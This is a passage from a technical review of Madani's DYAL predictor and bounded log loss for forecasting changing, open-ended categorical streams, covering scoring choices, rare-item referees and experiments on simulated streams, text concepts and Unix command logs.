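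The average loss can also rise while the forecasts improve. Suppose a stream contains ten items with a probability of 0.1 each. An empty forecast has zero loss on the first few arrivals. A predictor that has learned all ten probabilities has a loss of 2.31 nats per step, because the assessor scales each forecast down to 0.099. In one of Madani's tests on text, DYAL's average loss rose from 1.20 nats after 1,000 predictions to 2.15 after 10,000. Madani calls this counter-intuitive and undesirable, and developed the score mainly for comparing methods. Comparisons should therefore use the same stretch of the same stream.

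The referee's threshold is also a choice, and changing it can alter which method wins. Madani's default referee counts every past occurrence of an item. An item with a probability of 0.001 will have occurred about three times after 3,000 steps, and the referee then no longer marks it as rare, even though its probability is far below 0.01. It also doesn't mark as rare a command that was common last year and now appears once by mistake. Counting only the last 200 steps, as Madani does in one test, avoids both problems. However, an item with a steady probability of 0.01 occurs only twice in 200 steps on average, so such a referee would often mark it as rare.

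### Deviation rates when the true probabilities are known

In a simulation, the assessor knows the true probabilities and can compare the estimates with them directly. An estimate q of an item's true probability p deviates when q is 0 or when the larger of p/q and q/p exceeds a chosen limit d. The deviation rate is the share of steps at which this happens. With d = 2 and a true probability of 0.1, any estimate from 0.05 to 0.2 is acceptable.

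For a stream with many items, Madani uses two ways to count deviations. The first checks only the item that arrives, while the second counts a step if the estimate for any salient item deviates. Suppose a predictor is accurate except that it gives the salient item vi a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.02. With d = 2, the first method counts a deviation only when vi arrives, at 2% of steps, while the second counts one at every step.

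The limit has to allow for chance. Madani simulated plain counting for an item with a fixed probability of 0.1. After ten occurrences, the estimate was off by more than a factor of 1.1 in 74% of runs, by more than 1.5 in 18%, and by more than 2 in 2.4%. Even after 50 occurrences, it was off by more than 1.1 in 48% of runs. Estimates would therefore exceed a limit of 1.1 mostly by chance, at least for items whose probabilities change often.

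Deviation rates are easier to interpret than log loss, and they don't give common items extra weight when the assessor checks all salient items. But they count an estimate that is 2.1 times too high the same as one that is 100 times too high, and one that is 1.9 times too high the same as a perfect one. They also cover only items with a positive true probability. A predictor that still gives cd a probability of 0.2 after the user has stopped using it has no deviation for cd, though the error may show up in the estimates for other items.

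### Other scores for open-ended streams

Madani considered simpler ways to handle rare items, such as leaving them out of the average loss, but this rewards overconfidence. If item A has a probability of 0.8 and one-off items make up the rest, a forecast that gives A a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 on every scored step, while the correct forecast has a loss of 0.22 nats.

Another option is to report both the share of items a predictor treated as rare and its average log loss on the rest. Language modellers do something similar. According to *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), they commonly replace all words outside a model's vocabulary with one "unknown word" symbol. They then report the share of such words alongside the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss. Madani rejected this option because the two numbers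 are hard to combine. If one predictor treats 10% of items as rare and loses 1.5 nats on the rest, and another treats 12% as rare and loses 1.4, neither is clearly better.

The remaining alternatives measure different things. Suppose the forecast again gives A probability 0.55 and B 0.2, and the predictor reserves the other 0.25 for new items. The table shows the predictor's loss when the command `make` first occurs, and when `make` returns after the predictor has dropped it from memory but the referee no longer counts it as rare.

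| Score | Question it answers | New item | Forgotten item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded log loss | How well does the predictor track common items and the share of rare ones? | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Log loss with names | How short a file could record the stream? | 17.87 | 17.87 |
| Log loss on the pattern | How well does the predictor forecast repetitions? | 1.39 | Infinite |
| Brier score | How large are the errors in the probabilities? | 1.34 | 1.34 |

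Log loss with names requires a distribution over names as well as a probability that the item is new. The table uses the simple spelling model from earlier, which adds 16.48 nats for "make". *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018) trains a better spelling model and uses the context to predict how an unknown word is spelled. It reports that often 5–10% of the words in a test text never appeared in training, so their spelling can have a large effect on the total. The model doesn't add new words to its vocabulary, so it has to spell a new word again each time it appears.

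This score is the right one for compression, and it is strictly proper without a referee. It is less suited to comparing how well predictors track frequencies, because a better spelling model can outweigh worse tracking. *Latent Relation Language Models* (2019) reduces this problem by using the same character-level model to score unknown words for every method it tests on a data set. But a predictor that forgets items more often still has to spell more of them. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* warns that a model may have a higher perplexity only because its task is harder, for example because it has to tell unknown words apart.

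Scoring only the pattern ignores items' names, so the loss on a new item is finite as long as the predictor gives new items a positive probability. However, a returning item keeps its old number in the pattern, and a predictor with limited memory may have forgotten that item. If it gives the number probability 0, its loss is infinite. To avoid this, it would have to divide its remaining probability between new items and forgotten ones, which Madani's score doesn't require.

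The Brier score is always finite and needs no referee. In the table, the loss is 1 + 0.55² + 0.2² = 1.34, whichever unlisted item occurs. Each item adds its own squared error to the expected score, so the true probabilities of the recurring items are still the best forecast even if every one-off item is different.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses this property to score forecasts in which the forecaster gives one answer in their own words. If the answer's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is 1 − p² + (q − p)². It is lowest when the forecaster chooses the most likely answer and states its true probability.

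*From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) extends such scores to lists of the most likely classes by dividing the leftover probability equally among the unlisted ones. If the 0.25 left over in the example were divided among a million unlisted commands, each would get 0.00000025. The Brier score would stay practically unchanged at 1.34, but the log loss would be 15.2 nats and would keep growing with the number of possible commands.

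The Brier score is less sensitive than log loss to errors on rare items, and it isn't local. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that non-local rules can produce "unfortunate" evaluations and recommends always including the logarithmic score. In an open-ended stream, following that advice requires either modeling item names, which makes the loss depend on spelling, or capping the loss, which makes the score only nearly proper.

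## Experiments with finite-memory predictors

Madani tested sliding windows, decaying averages, queues and DYAL on simulated streams, text and typed commands. Unless stated otherwise, DYAL has its usual three counters per item and minimum learning rate of 0.001.

### One item, with and without change

In the simplest test, one item has a probability of 0.1 throughout a stream of 10,000 steps. In a harder test, the item's probability alternates between 0.25 and 0.025, staying at each value for about 400 or 2,000 steps. The item therefore occurs about 10 or 50 times, respectively, in each low-probability period. The table shows the deviation rate, here the share of steps at which the estimate was wrong by more than a factor of two. Each rate is an average over 200 streams for the fixed probability and 500 for the alternating one.

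| Predictor | Fixed at 0.1 | Change every 400 steps | Change every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues of five counters | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Queues of ten counters | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Average with fixed rate 0.01 | 1% | 36% | 13% |
| Average with fixed rate 0.001 | 7% | 76% | 56% |
| Average with rate falling to 0.001 | 0.2% | 67% | 49% |
| DYAL | 0.8% | 41% | 5% |

When the probability is fixed, the best method is the average with a falling rate, which is plain counting for the first 1,000 steps, and DYAL comes second. The five-counter queues do as badly when the probability is fixed as when it changes every 2,000 steps, so most of their errors come from chance variation in a handful of occurrences, not from slow reactions to change.

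Both averages with a rate of 0.001 are too slow to track changes every 400 steps. The fixed-rate estimate, by a rough calculation, eventually moves between about 0.12 and 0.16 and never gets near either true value. In Madani's test, it was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 at 99.6% of steps.

DYAL does best with the longer periods, but with the shorter ones it does worse than both queues and the average with a fixed rate of 0.01. It has to detect a change before it can reset an estimate, and Madani's plots show it misses some changes altogether. After a missed change, the old estimate adjusts only gradually, which can take much of a 400-step period.

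Madani also drew each new probability at random between 0.01 and 1 and changed it once the item had occurred at least 50 times. The deviation rate was then 10% for the ten-counter queues, 13% for DYAL and 21% for the fixed rate of 0.01. When every period also had to last at least 1,000 steps, the deviation rate fell to 2% for the queues and 4% for DYAL. With the limit tightened from 2 to 1.5, DYAL had the lower rate, at 8% against 10% for the queues. These last figures come from only 20 streams, and the differences are small compared with the variation between streams.

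### New items and reshuffled items

The multi-item streams are also about 10,000 steps long and have about five salient items at a time. All the probabilities change together once every salient item has occurred at least 10 times, which happens about 17 times per stream. In one version, new items replace all the old ones at each change. In the other, the same items mostly remain but their probabilities are redrawn and reshuffled, so an item's probability might go from 0.065 to 0.75. The table shows the average bounded log loss.

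| Predictor | New items | Reshuffled items |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from the true probabilities | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Queues of five counters | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Queues of ten counters | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Average with fixed rate 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Average with fixed rate 0.001 | 2.33 | 1.65 |
| DYAL, minimum rate 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| DYAL, minimum rate 0.001 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

The fixed-rate averages do much better with reshuffled items than with new ones, because their old estimates are still partly right after a reshuffle, whereas the estimate for a new item has to rise from zero. DYAL with a minimum rate of 0.001 is the only predictor in the table that does worse with reshuffled items, probably because it adopts the queue estimate for a new item without a test but replaces the estimate for a familiar item only if the difference is significant.

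The choice of rate can therefore decide which method wins. When each item had to occur 50 times before a change, DYAL with a minimum rate of 0.01 had a lower loss than every average and queue Madani tried on all 50 streams with new items. With reshuffled items, it beat an average whose rate fell to 0.01 on 41 of 50 streams, but DYAL with a minimum rate of 0.001 lost to the same average on 42. DYAL with a minimum rate of 0.01 also beat a sliding window of 100 steps, the best length Madani tried, on every new-item stream and on more than 40 of the 50 reshuffled ones.

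In another test, all the salient items had probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. With frequent changes, DYAL beat the ten-counter queues and both kinds of average on all 50 streams when its minimum rate was 0.01, and lost to each of them on all 50 when it was 0.001. The results support Madani's description of DYAL as less sensitive to the rate than the plain averages, but DYAL can still lose every comparison if the rate is poorly chosen.

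Despite their low losses, the predictors also made large errors on less common items. In the streams with frequent changes and new items, DYAL with a minimum rate of 0.01 misestimated the arriving item's probability by more than a factor of 1.5 at only 9% of steps, compared with 20% for the fixed rate of 0.01. But at least one salient item had an error this large at 94% of steps for DYAL and 86% for the fixed rate.

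One-off items make up only 1–2% of these simulated streams, so the streams are easier to predict than the command data. In the command data, Madani's referee, the program that marks rare items, marked 5–13% of steps under its default setting.

### Concepts built from text

Expedition, a program that implements Prediction Games, builds new concepts by joining concepts that occur side by side in about 120,000 research abstracts. Each concept predicts the concept to its right. The streams of concepts to be predicted change only because Expedition creates new concepts. For example, after it creates "be", a separate "e" follows "b" less often.

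Madani recorded 104 of these streams over four runs. They range from 75 to 48,000 items in length, with a median of 1,200, and the longest contain nearly 1,000 distinct concepts. In this simplified version of Expedition, the forecasts don't affect which concepts the program creates or uses, so all the predictors receive the same streams. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the feedback that a full system would have.

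DYAL had an average loss of 2.39 nats, compared with 2.56 for a fixed rate of 0.01, 2.60 for queues of three counters and 2.71 for an average whose rate fell to 0.01. The 0.17-nat difference between DYAL and the fixed rate is equivalent to giving every arriving item a 19% higher probability. DYAL beat the fixed rate of 0.01 on all 104 streams and the three-counter queues on 103. A fixed rate of 0.005 did better against DYAL, beating it on 16 streams.

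These results don't depend much on the referee. Madani varied its threshold, the number of past occurrences up to which it marks an item as rare, from 0 to 3. At every threshold, DYAL won at least 77 of the 104 streams against each of these four rivals. DYAL's own settings made little difference either. With two counters per item instead of three, its loss was 2.38, and with five it was 2.40.

Some of DYAL's advantage must come from something other than tracking change. Madani also ran Expedition without creating new concepts, so each character was used only to predict the next character and the probabilities stayed fixed. DYAL still had the lowest loss, although counting should do well under these conditions. After 10,000 predictions its average loss was 2.15 nats, against 2.27 for ten-counter queues, 2.37 for a fixed rate of 0.01 and 2.44 for a rate falling to 0.01.

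Madani's explanation is that the plain averages handle first occurrences badly. A fixed-rate average gives every new item the same starting probability, whether or not it will recur, and an average with a falling rate may start far too high. DYAL instead waits for an item to recur. The 10,000 forecasts were also spread over nearly 100 characters, each with its own predictor, so many predictors were still at an early stage. The same advantage probably helped DYAL on the 104 concept streams, of which 46 have fewer than 1,000 items.

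### Unix commands

The command data come from two collections. The first contains 205 to 12,000 commands from each of 52 scientists, with a median of 1,800. The second, Masquerade, was built for research on detecting intruders. Madani used the first 5,000 commands of each of its 50 users, because other people's commands are mixed in after that. In each collection, the median user typed about 100 different commands. Madani removed the commands' arguments and gave each user a single predictor, which forecasts from recent frequencies without using the previous command as context.

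A learning rate of about 0.05 worked best, both for the fixed-rate average and as DYAL's minimum rate. At that rate, an average fluctuates as much as an estimate from only the last 39 commands. Short queues also did better than long ones. On the scientists' data, the loss was 2.58 nats with queues of two counters, 2.69 with queues of ten, and 2.36 with DYAL. Madani takes the high rate and the short queues as signs that users' habits change quickly.

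To test this further, Madani stopped the predictors from learning halfway through each stream. On both collections, the loss rose well above that of predictors that continued to learn. When Madani did the same with Expedition's character streams, the loss hardly changed. Madani also joined copies of each command sequence end to end. If the probabilities were stable, DYAL should have little to relearn when the second copy starts. For one scientist with 1,490 commands, DYAL's highest learning rate made 10 jumps in the first copy and 7 in each later one. It also jumped repeatedly on nearly all the other sequences.

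However, Madani notes that users often repeat a command several times in a row. Such streaks favour a high learning rate even if the user's long-term habits are stable, because the command just typed is likely to be typed again. A predictor that has stopped learning can't exploit streaks, and a streak can trigger a reset in every copy of a sequence. The tests therefore show that recent commands are informative, but they don't distinguish the effect of changing habits from that of short streaks. A baseline that always predicts the last command would have helped show how much of the predictors' success came from streaks.

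### How the referee changes the ranking

With the default referee, DYAL had a lower loss than the fixed-rate average for 46 of the 52 scientists but for only 10 of the 50 Masquerade users. Both predictors used a rate of 0.05. The table shows the number of users for whom DYAL had the lower loss under different referees.

| The referee marks an item as rare if it has occurred | Scientists (of 52) | Masquerade (of 50) |
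|---|---|---|
| At most once so far | 34 | Fewer than 10 |
| At most twice so far (default) | 46 | 10 |
| At most four times so far | More than 46 | 37 |
| At most once in the last 200 steps | Not reported | 47 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 reversed the result, although it increased the share of Masquerade steps marked as rare only from 5% to 8%. When an item is marked as rare, a predictor that does not list it avoids the maximum loss. This reduces DYAL's loss more because DYAL leaves more probability unassigned than the fixed-rate average does. At a rate of 0.05, the fixed-rate average keeps one-off items listed for so long that its unassigned probability is only about a fifth of those items' share of the stream.

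Suppose that share is 8% and DYAL leaves the right amount unassigned. The mark then lowers DYAL's loss by about 2.1 nats and the fixed-rate average's by about 0.4. Over the extra 3% of steps, or 150 commands per user, the difference could add up to about 250 nats, or 0.05 nats per step averaged over all steps, which could easily decide a close comparison.

Madani suggests that many Masquerade commands are common while in use, but not in use long enough for DYAL to detect them and then refine its estimates. The pseudocode supports this. DYAL starts listing a new command only after its third use, and a command that returns after several hundred steps typically goes unlisted for its first three or four uses. The fixed-rate average lists a new or returning command after a single use.

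The default referee counts all past occurrences, so DYAL gets the maximum loss each time a formerly common command returns when DYAL no longer lists it. The 200-step referee marks the first two uses after a long break as rare and so removes much of this loss. In the pseudocode, the default threshold exactly matches DYAL's delay for new commands, because the referee marks the first three uses as rare. With a threshold of 1, the referee no longer marks the third use, so DYAL gets the maximum loss for it.

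It is unclear which referee is better. Madani's stated aim is to require a forecast only after a few "sufficiently recent" observations, and a 200-step referee fits that aim better than one that counts all past occurrences. But Madani reports results with this referee only for the Masquerade data, where DYAL had lost under the default. Someone building a command assistant might also prefer the default referee, since it is useful to predict a command that a user has just started typing again. For that purpose, the simpler fixed-rate average may be better on streams like Masquerade.

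### Tuned rates and missing rivals

All these results come from one author, Madani, who also designed DYAL, the bounded log loss and the referee. Madani chose the rate of 0.05 for the Unix comparison because it gave the lowest loss on the same data. Someone forecasting a live stream would have to choose the rate beforehand, and DYAL's usual minimum of 0.001 did noticeably worse on these streams. Tuning also helps the plain averages, which gain more from it because they are more sensitive to the rate. On the Expedition streams, DYAL with its default settings beat averages that used much better rates than 0.001.

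A count of wins also omits their size. A method that is slightly better for 40 users and much worse for 10 would win 40 to 10 but could have a higher average loss.

The experiments on simulated streams, Expedition and Unix commands don't include Bayesian changepoint detection, fixed share or any other method that switches between experts. They also don't include an adaptive window such as Mazzetto's or ADWIN. Fixed share would be an especially useful comparison because it doesn't require choosing a learning rate in advance. A mixture of DYAL and a fixed-rate average might do about as well as the better of the two for each user. Madani mentions expert methods as future work.

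Text compressors use close relatives of the decaying average, such as the PAQ update that Mattern analysed. Madani's comparison doesn't include a compressor's estimator with its own settings, so it is unclear how DYAL would compare with methods that engineers have tuned for decades on long sequences of characters.

### Other tests on categorical streams

Few other experiments combine categorical forecasts, changing probabilities and an open-ended set of items. Madani cites a detector for changes in categorical streams, but it assumes a known, fixed list of items. Its developers measured how many changes it found at an acceptable rate of false alarms, which doesn't show how good a predictor's forecasts would be between alarms.

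*Evolving Markov Chains* (2024) compares change detectors on simulated streams with stable periods of 1,500 to 2,000 steps. Its own method had the highest F1 score, and a detector that also uses the probabilities of moving from one item to the next came second. ADWIN did poorly because some changes were hard to detect from the items' frequencies alone. For example, a user might alternate between ls and cd, then type each in long runs. Both commands have a frequency of one half throughout, so a detector that monitors only frequencies would miss the change.

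A single DYAL predictor for the whole stream would have the same limitation, except for brief reactions to the runs. Expedition avoids this by giving each concept its own predictor. In a predictor for what follows ls, the probability of cd would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which is easy to detect. However, each predictor then receives only part of the stream. Madani used one predictor per user for the Unix data because most individual commands would have had only a few hundred observations.

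A more recent test uses real streams, but each has only two possible outcomes. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) evaluates eight methods on four public data sets in their recorded order: whether bank clients take up a deposit, which way an electricity price moves, whether flights are delayed and whether an office is occupied. Each method receives some information about the case before it forecasts, and numerical inputs are scaled using only earlier steps. The paper's own method had the lowest Brier score on the electricity and office data but not on the other two. These tests follow the same loop as Madani's, but new outcomes never appear.

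Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2025), in *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features*, allow an unlimited number of items, but use them as inputs for predicting something else. For instance, a user name could help predict fraud. Their method stores a fixed-size table of numbers. Several hash functions turn each item's name into row numbers, and those rows together represent the item, so a new item needs no new memory. With 1,000 rows and two hash functions, the chance that two given items share the same pair of rows is on the order of one in a million.

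Items can still share individual rows, so learning about one item may damage what the model has learned about another. To limit this, Li and colleagues store a mean and a measure of uncertainty for each number in the table. Each update starts from the previous values and changes a number less when its uncertainty is low. In tests on classification, sequence modelling and recommendation, their method outperformed the alternatives while using as little as 2–4% of the memory of a table with one row per item.

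Madani's method deals with limited memory by deleting the records of items that haven't occurred for a long time, whereas shared rows let a model retain something about every item, including one that returns after a year. Li and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating in their model gives the same result in whatever order the data arrive. They count this as an advantage, but it is one only as long as the relationship between an item and the outcome stays fixed.
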